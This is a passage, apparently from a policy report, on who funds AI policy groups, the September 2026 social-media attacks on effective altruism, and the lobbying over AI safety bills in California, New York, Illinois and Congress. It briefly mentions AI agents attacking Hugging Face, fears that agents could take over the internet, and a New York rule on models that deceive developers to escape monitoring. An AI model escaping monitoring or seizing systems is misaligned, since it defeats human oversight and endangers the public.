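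| Inclusive Abundance | Open Philanthropy (one small grant) | More energy for AI; more money for the federal standards agency's AI work | Mixed |
| Niskanen Center | Google, Stand Together, Arnold Ventures, Hewlett | None among the statements the critics collected | No evidence either way |

All the groups except Niskanen want to make data centres or their power supply easier to build, as statements collected by the Revolving Door Project show. The Institute for Progress proposed much faster environmental permits for clusters of AI computers that would each need as much power as several nuclear plants. One of its papers covers gas pipelines as well as power lines. FAI's Thomas Hochman told a House committee that environmental review had "constrained" the construction of data centres.

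Those positions would help AI companies, but they are weak evidence of donor control, because a group devoted to building energy and infrastructure would probably take them anyway. Thompson said he hoped AI's demand for power could be "the horse that pulls the cart" of permitting reform for clean energy, treating AI as a means to a goal he already had. The project quotes him to show that abundance means more data centres. He does want many more of them, but his reason for wanting them matters in judging whose interests he serves.

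Positions on AI regulation distinguish the groups more clearly. The Abundance Institute repeated its call for Congress to preempt state AI laws after a Senate hearing in May 2025, according to The Sling. Preemption is also the main demand of Leading the Future, and it does not follow from Klein and Thompson's complaint about housing and railways. However, the institute's main known funder is a Koch-linked donor, not an AI company. Koch-linked donors have opposed regulation in many industries for decades, and they probably chose the institute's founder for views he already held.

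Chamber of Progress is the clearest match and the least surprising, because it is a trade association. One of its partners, Andreessen Horowitz, is also a main funder of Leading the Future. Chamber of Progress has described its work as part of a growing "abundance" movement, so the critics are right that at least one member of the movement speaks for technology companies. Readers who know who its partners are can discount what it says. But a legislator may mistake a trade association and a think tank for independent sources, as with the comments on federal rules that Bertrand and colleagues studied.

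The Institute for Progress opposes selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, a position that would cost Nvidia money. This counts against the broad claim that the institute serves "the technology industry", but it doesn't rule out a bias towards Anthropic, which needs large data centres and had a connection to Coefficient Giving's backers through Moskovitz's early investment. The position would not cost Anthropic money, since Anthropic also supports export controls and competes with Chinese developers. It also fits the security worries of Coefficient Giving's AI staff, who funded research on chip controls elsewhere. The policy groups' statements in the Revolving Door Project's collection are mostly about energy, where chip makers and AI developers have the same interests. The collection includes nothing on export controls, which divide them.

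Inclusive Abundance lists AI's energy needs among the movement's opportunities. Its founder, Derek Kaufman, also endorsed more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build the government's AI capacity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's pro-regulation group, backed the same request. Companies often prefer the agency's voluntary standards to binding rules, so supporting its funding does not put Kaufman much at odds with them. Still, his endorsement fits poorly with the project's conclusion that abundance groups would benefit firms "that want less regulatory scrutiny".

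Only FAI offers much evidence that it changed policy. It wrote that Trump's 2025 AI plan "reflects many of the recommendations" Hochman had developed, including faster permits for data centres. Think tanks often claim credit for policies, and the administration already wanted those permits. But if FAI's account is accurate, it gave officials detailed proposals they could use, the kind of help Hall and Deardorff say lobbyists give their allies.

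The strongest evidence against this allegation is in Rosen's leaked pitch. He wrote that the Abundance Network had built its San Francisco operation with Scott Wiener's policy and political team, and five of the six key staff he listed had worked for Wiener. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Chamber of Progress opposed. Chris Larsen, a major donor to the network's campaign arm, later funded a super PAC that supports AI regulation. Their records don't prove that the network itself favours AI rules, since both men may have joined it over housing. But a network meant to shield AI companies from regulation would be unlikely to choose Wiener as its closest political ally.

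The critics have shown that technology founders pay for much of the movement and that its energy policies would help their industry, but not that the money produced those policies. On AI regulation, the groups disagree along roughly the same lines as their donors.

### The left's case against effective altruism

The same writers often treat effective altruism as another product of the technology elite. In 2024, *The American Prospect* suggested that abundance gave effective altruists a new cause to rally around after Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. In October 2026, after the Defense Department attacked effective altruism by name, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) sided with neither the department nor the movement. It argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves.

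Bankman-Fried is the best example for this view, since he presented his fortune as a means of doing good while he stole from his customers. The view is weaker as a general account of donors' motives, because it doesn't fit the AI dispute well. Marc Andreessen belongs to the same elite and spends heavily against the groups that effective altruists fund. The photograph above Gyauch-Lewis's article shows Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, at a protest outside OpenAI's offices. Meeting his demands would destroy much of the wealth that, on this view, the philosophy exists to defend.

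Nathalie Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) places effective altruism among seven overlapping movements that the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres call TESCREAL. The acronym also covers transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human limits, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Maréchal argues that billionaires who expect AI to surpass humanity are using that belief to replace democracy with their own rule. The label is useful for tracing where ideas came from but much less useful for predicting what people want from government, because some who expect superhuman AI are racing to build it and others are campaigning to ban it.

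A more specific complaint is about the rules safety advocates propose. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) compared two open letters from July 2026. In one, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations called for wider use of models that anyone can download and modify, and more than 270 had signed by early August. In the other, *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked for a slowdown.

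Tim Scott thinks the two letters would fit together all too well. Companies would embed AI throughout the economy, while a handful of developers kept the most powerful systems and became "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules". Scott is predicting regulatory capture, which could happen even if the employees who signed were sincere. Whether it did would depend on the details of the law. A regulator would struggle to contradict the companies if it relied on their staff and data rather than its own testers. David Sacks also warns that AI regulation would protect the leading firms, but he concludes that government should regulate less, while Scott objects that neither letter challenges corporate ownership of the technology.

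## Social media data on the September 2026 attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026, the accusation that a hidden network spreads fear of AI moved from specialist articles to the social network X, where official government accounts took it up. Posts on X are public and dated, so researchers can use them to trace how an argument spreads, but they are much weaker evidence of who planned or paid for it.

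### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Mills (2026) quoted him in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* as saying that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

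The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total views of Coxon's seven posts at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI had received. The total was 173 million by 25 September, according to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), so about 98% of those views came in the first five days. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of people who saw the posts is lower than these totals.

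Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September that accepted much of the warning. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face in July showed what could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

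1. AI companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once and asked governments to require other leading developers to take it too. He did not propose to stop training models.

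Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Musk had already signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, though Berkowitz presented his support as a surprise.

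The executives may have had more than one motive. Berkowitz pointed out that endorsing safety might have been their only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, since members of Congress were already demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. That night David Sacks, who had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for a year, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, the announcement was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

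That was a reasonable test, and Anthropic had partly met it by committing to outside evaluators, though letting evaluators in does not by itself mean slowing down. Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

### The administration's response

President Trump wrote six posts about AI on 14 September, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He called the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" and asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

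Sacks thought regulation would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors, while Trump thought it would ruin both companies. This contradiction suggests that the attacks weren't centrally scripted, although political campaigns often try several messages at once.

Attacks on effective altruism by name began at about the same time. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House shared the post. Scribner reported on 15 September that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On the day of Trump's posts, *The Free Press* published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* by Sankar (2026), an executive at the data company Palantir. Sankar called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its adherents to Lenin's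 revolutionary vanguard.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's best-known remark on effective altruism, a complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric", predates the September attacks by months. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes it without a date alongside his department's September post, but *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) shows that he made it on 27 February. He was objecting to the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models, so the remark cannot have been a reaction to Coxon or to Amodei's essay. It is evidence that the Pentagon already had a dispute with Anthropic and already blamed effective altruism for it.

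There is fairly good evidence of an organised effort within the government. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported on 17 September that the administration was running a pro-AI meme campaign and casting effective altruists as the enemy. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the movement, later wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) that an internal memo circulating in the White House accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families".

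Sankar had also mocked the movement's concern for shrimp. Although the shared example might point to contact between him and the White House, either writer could have found it without help, because his essay was public and some effective altruists do campaign for the welfare of farmed shrimp.

Singer replied that effective altruists had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. He linked the attacks to the administration's cuts to foreign aid. Most of the attacks came within days of Amodei's proposal, so their timing fits the dispute over AI better.

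### The Model Republic study

Tyler Johnston published the most systematic account of these attacks on 25 September in Model Republic, an online newsletter. Johnston wanted to know whether the criticism was sincere or part of a campaign connected to the AI industry, its super PACs and the White House.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and to identify dozens of accounts that had promoted the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR cannot be trusted, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had circulated for a long time, but all nine became much more common after Coxon's resignation. One chart shows how often each account posted each day, which helps readers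 see whether a few prolific users produced a peak.

The nine lines of attack vary considerably in quality. The argument about liability law is an ordinary policy position. The "woke left" charge has some factual basis, because Forlini reports that about 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists leaned left. But their politics have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control.

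Johnston concluded that "an overlapping web" of accounts with links to the White House, the industry and its political operatives had produced or amplified much of the criticism. He also found that people with no known industry ties had posted heavily.

| Account or person | Known link |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC network funded mainly by Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investor in AI companies; its founders fund Leading the Future |
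| Innovation Council Action | Supports Trump's AI agenda; backed by Sacks |
| Alliance for the Future | Opposes AI regulation; donors undisclosed |
| White House | Government |
| *All-In* podcast | Co-hosted by Sacks; ties to the White House and Innovation Council Action |
| Brian Roemmele | None known |
| Mike Adams, the "Health Ranger" | None known |
| Jim Stewartson | None known; a critic on the left |

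A few other commentators had uncertain links to the industry. Stewartson's reasons were nearly the opposite of the industry's, since he dismisses fears about AI as hype that helps the companies.

The study establishes that organisations with a financial or political stake in light regulation took an active part in the attacks, most of them openly. Leading the Future exists to oppose strict AI rules, so its participation is unsurprising in a week when AI companies themselves asked for some. Readers who saw its name on a post could easily find out its position. The posts provide much less evidence for the more serious allegation that the industry arranged for apparently independent people to repeat its message.

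### How much the timing can prove

Johnston chose accounts because they had promoted the arguments he was studying. This is a sensible way to find the most vocal critics, but it cannot establish what share of all critics have ties to the industry. Lobbying groups write about AI policy professionally, so they will turn up in almost any search on the subject. Someone who criticised effective altruism only once, or in different words, is much more likely to be missed.

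The charts also follow only the chosen accounts, with no comparison group. The sharp rises are hard to interpret because Coxon's resignation increased discussion of AI safety of every kind. Suppose X users had been writing 1,000 posts a day about AI safety, 50 of which called effective altruism a cult. If the discussion grew tenfold and nobody changed their mind, there would be 500 such posts a day. A chart of the attacks would show a sharp peak, although they still made up 5% of the discussion. If the number rose to 1,500 instead, their share would triple to 15%, and extra attention alone would not explain the increase. Even then, the cause could be a campaign or a sincere reaction to Amodei's proposal.

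It would help to compare the critics' posts with those of AI safety supporters, who presumably also posted more that week, and with the same critics' posts after the Hugging Face attack became public in July. If the critics had reacted just as quickly in July, with no sign of a campaign, their speed in September would be unremarkable.

Posting at the same time also doesn't prove coordination, because everyone was responding to the same news. METR, one target of the attacks, was little known outside the field until Amodei named it as a possible evaluator inside the world's leading AI companies. That gave critics an obvious reason to examine its staff and funding, as the Foundation for Freedom Online did nine days later. Johnston himself thought the essay had probably prompted the interest in METR.

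Several left-wing writers attacked effective altruism in the same weeks without any apparent connection to the industry. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, published on 18 September, called the movement "a dangerous cult", which is nearly the phrase that Johnston tracked on the right. Émile Torres had turned against effective altruism around 2019 and made the same charge in December 2025. Torres's stated reason for repeating it was Anthropic's approaching share offering, which Torres expected to bring the movement billions of dollars. Five days later, Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, used Trump's attack as the occasion for a separate one in *The Nation*, and Gyauch-Lewis followed in October. An analyst who looked only at dates and vocabulary could place all three writers in a campaign that they would have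 found repellent.

Wang's article about the safety groups also inferred premeditation from timing. Opponents of regulation could fairly object if readers accepted that kind of inference about only one side. Better evidence in both cases would be messages assigning talking points, drafts shared with several people in advance, unusual wording that appeared in many posts before any public source had used it, or payment records. The White House memo comes closest to such evidence in this episode, but it concerns the government, and nobody has shown that the industry's accounts received it.

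Johnston is also a participant in the dispute, as the founder of The Midas Project, the AI company watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed. He wrote that some tabloid articles "look as if they may have been planted", but this is only a suspicion. He acknowledged that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and said they deserve scepticism. His position probably influenced his choice of question more than his data, since anyone can look up the accounts he named. A researcher with no stake in the outcome who ran the same search on supporters of AI safety would very likely find many accounts that depend on the same few donors.

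Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a concerted messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". The evidence supports the weaker claim that both sides have paid advocates who react quickly to news and repeat each other's arguments, and that both attract unpaid people who agree with them.

### Influencer campaigns

The evidence of organised promotion is stronger for the influencer campaigns that *Wired* traced to Build American AI and *The Washington Post* traced to several AI safety groups. Neither investigation shows that anyone paid for the September posts on X. The left-of-centre influencers whom Build American AI recruited were also poorly suited to the September attack, which presented AI safety as a left-wing cause. They were useful for reaching viewers who would distrust a message from a Republican or a venture capitalist.

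Outsiders may never learn the full cost of such work. A nonprofit's federal tax return lists the five highest-paid contractors that received more than a minimum amount, so it may show which vendor ran a campaign, but it will not list the influencers the vendor hired.

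## Case histories of AI bills that the funders fought over

Since 2024, AI companies, investors and safety groups have fought over bills in California, New York, Illinois and Congress. The results have been more mixed than Campaign Legal Center's view that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for" would suggest. Dated drafts of individual bills are better evidence than payment records of whether money changed policy.

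Comparing a bill's drafts shows which clauses were removed, when, and whether lobbyists had asked for their removal. Lobbying reports and fundraisers add evidence about access to officials. None of these records can show what a legislature or governor would have done if nobody had spent money.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed a way to turn those models off.

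Outside groups can formally sponsor bills in California. Three groups sponsored SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The others were Encode and Economic Security Project Action, which works mainly on economic inequality.

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did, though it cautioned that members don't necessarily agree with everything their trade groups do. OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned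 against the bill, and one of its partners warned that other states would copy it. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that investors had mobilized a network of AI companies, making the opposition look larger than it was.

It is not known how much the companies spent on SB 1047. Lobbying spending in California reached a record of nearly $168 million in the third quarter of 2024, according to CalMatters (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reported that Google alone spent $10.7 million, but Google was also fighting a bill that would have made platforms pay news outlets. Google's disclosure listed more than 30 bills and did not break down the spending by bill, according to LAist. On 13 September, while SB 1047 was on Governor Gavin Newsom's desk, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators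 and the lieutenant governor. The legislators had already voted on the bill, and Newsom was not among the recipients.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with enormous computing power, so his stated objection cannot fully explain both decisions. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more to him. Companies had also complained about the heavier duties in SB 1047.

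SB 53 came out of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect some employees who raise concerns. Its three sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and an affiliate of the Economic Security Project. The Secure AI Project takes money from individuals and nonprofits but not from companies, according to Longterm Wiki's *Secure AI Project*. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Three other business groups, including the technology trade group TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

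Legislators did amend it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from the last days of the session, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Among them were these:

- The bill lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue that made a company a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
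- Some kinds of safety incident now counted only if they caused harm.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.

Legislative staff rarely attribute amendments to opponents this plainly, so the list is good evidence that the opposition changed the text. It is weaker evidence that the companies' spending caused the changes, because Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto and had reason to accept a narrower one regardless. The San Francisco Public Press asked for records of his contacts with industry, but legislative officials declined to release them.

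Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the company spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, but The Almanac reported that it spent just over $200,000 on all its California lobbying in 2025. Google spent more than $3.5 million that year on lobbying related to technology budgets and generative AI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The safety groups and Anthropic were probably outspent, but the bill still became law, with many of their opponents' edits.

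### Congress and the White House against state laws

While SB 53 was before the California legislature, Congress considered blocking such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Large technology companies backed the idea. Eight of them spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, Minkin's analysis for Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics. That sum covers all of their federal lobbying, including ByteDance's effort to keep TikTok legal in the United States.

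On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a clear defeat for the better-funded side. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to drop it after a compromise collapsed.

AI safety groups campaigned against the moratorium, but many of its most influential opponents did not depend on those groups' donors. Seventeen Republican governors, who wanted to keep their states' powers, asked congressional leaders to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who helped lead the effort to remove it, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. Child-safety groups had been fighting technology companies over social media for years. A Republican Senate had more reason to listen to these opponents than to nonprofits funded by a major Democratic donor, so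 the moratorium might well have failed even if AI safety donors had spent nothing.

Supporters of preemption tried again later that year with the annual defence policy bill and failed, according to The American Prospect. NOTUS attributed both defeats to bipartisan opposition. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received a record sum of almost $130 million for AI-related work that year. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

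President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and tied some federal funding to whether states enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade states to back down. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group founded in 1994, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is another opponent of preemption whose objections don't rest on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

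The next proposal in Congress came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The freeze was much shorter than the 2025 moratorium and came with federal duties for the largest developers. The earlier defeats had probably made it harder to win support for preemption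 without such concessions.

Congress had still not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026. Athena Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicted that differing state laws would survive the Democrats' midterm gains, but said the new Congress might pass a federal standard.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after the governor's rewrite

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows the closest comparison, because the legislature passed one text and the governor replaced it with another. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored the bill, which passed in June 2025. After lobbying the legislature without success, industry groups turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). A New York governor can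 sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass changes, known as chapter amendments, which Hochul and the sponsors could negotiate in private.

The most visible opponent was the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that both investors wanted Hochul to veto the bill. State records show that the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract promised "grassroots mobilization" through social media and petitions. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against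 the bill, and Google displayed the advertisements more than six million times. Alphabet and Meta focused their New York lobbying on similar bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

According to WSKG (2025), a public broadcaster, lobbyists especially wanted Hochul to remove a ban on releasing models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which they called vague. Parents and consumer advocates opposed the lobbyists. More than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged, according to a news report quoted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025).

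Both sides also helped to raise money for Hochul's re-election. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in nearly $250,000, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed by the San Francisco Public Press. Ron Conway, the investor who gave to Leading the Future's network, and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers too. Sources told The American Prospect that Hochul had delayed her decision so that she could collect as much as possible from each side. If so, the fundraisers are evidence that both sides had access to her, but do not explain why she moved towards one of them.

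In December Hochul proposed to replace the whole bill with the wording of California's SB 53, with minimal changes, as Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reported. Legislators took this as a final offer and thought a veto likely, according to City & State (2025). The two sides nevertheless reached a deal, and she signed the bill on 19 December. She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

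The table compares three official New York State Senate texts: the original bill, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025); the later print that both chambers passed; and the replacement, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Clause | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
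| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Same | No ban; the developer must describe how it reviews risks before release |
| Scale of harm covered | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
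| Theft of a model's weights | Report if it demonstrates a higher risk of critical harm | Same | Report if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and state homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office that can write rules |
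| Ownership disclosure and fees | None | None | Required of large developers |

The change to the ban on releasing dangerous models most clearly matches what lobbyists asked for. The ban had also covered some internal use, because the version that passed defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for training and testing. The final law counts only making a model available to outsiders, but it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

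The change to incident reporting may matter as much. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Under the bill as passed, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft, because it raised the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until someone dies or is injured. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law had become a record of disasters instead of an early warning. That is mostly right, though developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The Tarbell Center, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, supported the article with a grant, but readers can check the article's main claim against the two texts.

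The new revenue threshold helps start-ups that have high costs and little revenue. The bill that passed would have fully covered a start-up that had spent $300 million on training and had no sales. Under the final law, that start-up must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the clause on fines for breaking these duties names only large developers. Google has to comply under either version. Of all the changes, this one best fits the interests of venture capital firms, which own shares in such start-ups. But it came with California's wording, so no investor had to ask for it separately.

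For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million in the original bill to $10 million in the version that passed, and then to $1 million in the final law. Only the second cut followed the campaign aimed at Hochul.

The audit requirement was also removed before that campaign. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) states that New York passed an audit clause and then lost it in negotiations, but the version that passed in June had no such clause. Its removal might reflect earlier industry pressure or ordinary consultation. Bores told Transformer that he had shown drafts to the leading AI companies since 2024 and that some had engaged with the details.

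Some of the rewrite made the law stricter. The final text covers smaller disasters, adds a report for each new model and sets up a dedicated office. The sponsors also won back several points that Hochul's proposal had removed, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul had wanted to give companies 15 days to report incidents, as California does. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline, which runs from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. It also requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe only their approach.

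Hochul explained her rewrite by saying that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI and had championed state spending on AI computing, so she might have weakened this bill without any campaign. Still, a Tech:NYC representative had said that the group wanted the act to resemble California's law more closely, and Hochul's proposal made that change. Tech:NYC welcomed the result in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). Industry opposition very probably contributed to the rewrite, although the investors who wanted a veto didn't get one. The record doesn't show how much donations and advertising mattered compared with the companies' arguments or Hochul's existing views.

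### Illinois and the return of the audit

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which includes the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The law largely follows those two states' laws but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, most of the law takes effect in January 2027, the audits begin in 2028, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

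OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The American Innovators Network, TechNet, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress objected to the audits or to the whole bill. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House unanimously, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, argued that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers (Schweikert 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). This argument was weak for most start-ups, because the bill's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that $500 million was "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, made the more practical objection that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door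 neighbour from acting as an auditor.

Legislators then amended the bill to specify who could perform an audit and what it should cover, move a deadline from 2027 to 2028, and clarify that the act created no civil liability. The amendments drew on requests from the state emergency agency, Senate Republicans, the AI company Anthropic and the safety group Secure AI, whose policy director had helped to shape the bill. The published account does not attribute each change to a particular requester.

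The audit is fairly modest. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough. Scott Wisor of Secure AI acknowledged that a company could follow its plan and still release something dangerous. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights added that auditors cannot test vague promises, such as a company's statement that it "may" consult outside experts. A company could therefore make the audit easy to pass by keeping its plan vague. That makes the audit easier to support, so the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic are only limited evidence that either company was willing to accept a serious burden.

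OpenAI also supported the bill because it favored what it called "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws become a national standard without Congress, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Some opponents feared that the audit would make the state laws less uniform.

Comparing the states suggests that the position of the leading developers mattered more than how much opponents spent. Audit requirements failed in California against broad industry opposition and passed in Illinois when the two best-known developers were in favour. But by 2026, legislators in Illinois could also cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public, and build on two existing laws. Three states are too few to show which difference was decisive.

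The vote also divided the interests behind Leading the Future. OpenAI, whose president is one of its largest donors, supported the bill, while a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz fought the audit requirement and lost.

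## Opinion polls and message experiments

Groups on both sides of these fights tell legislators that voters agree with them. Polls from very different sponsors find that most Americans want stronger rules for AI companies. But the size of the majority depends heavily on how the question is worded, and very few voters name AI as their main reason for choosing a candidate.

### Pace and rules

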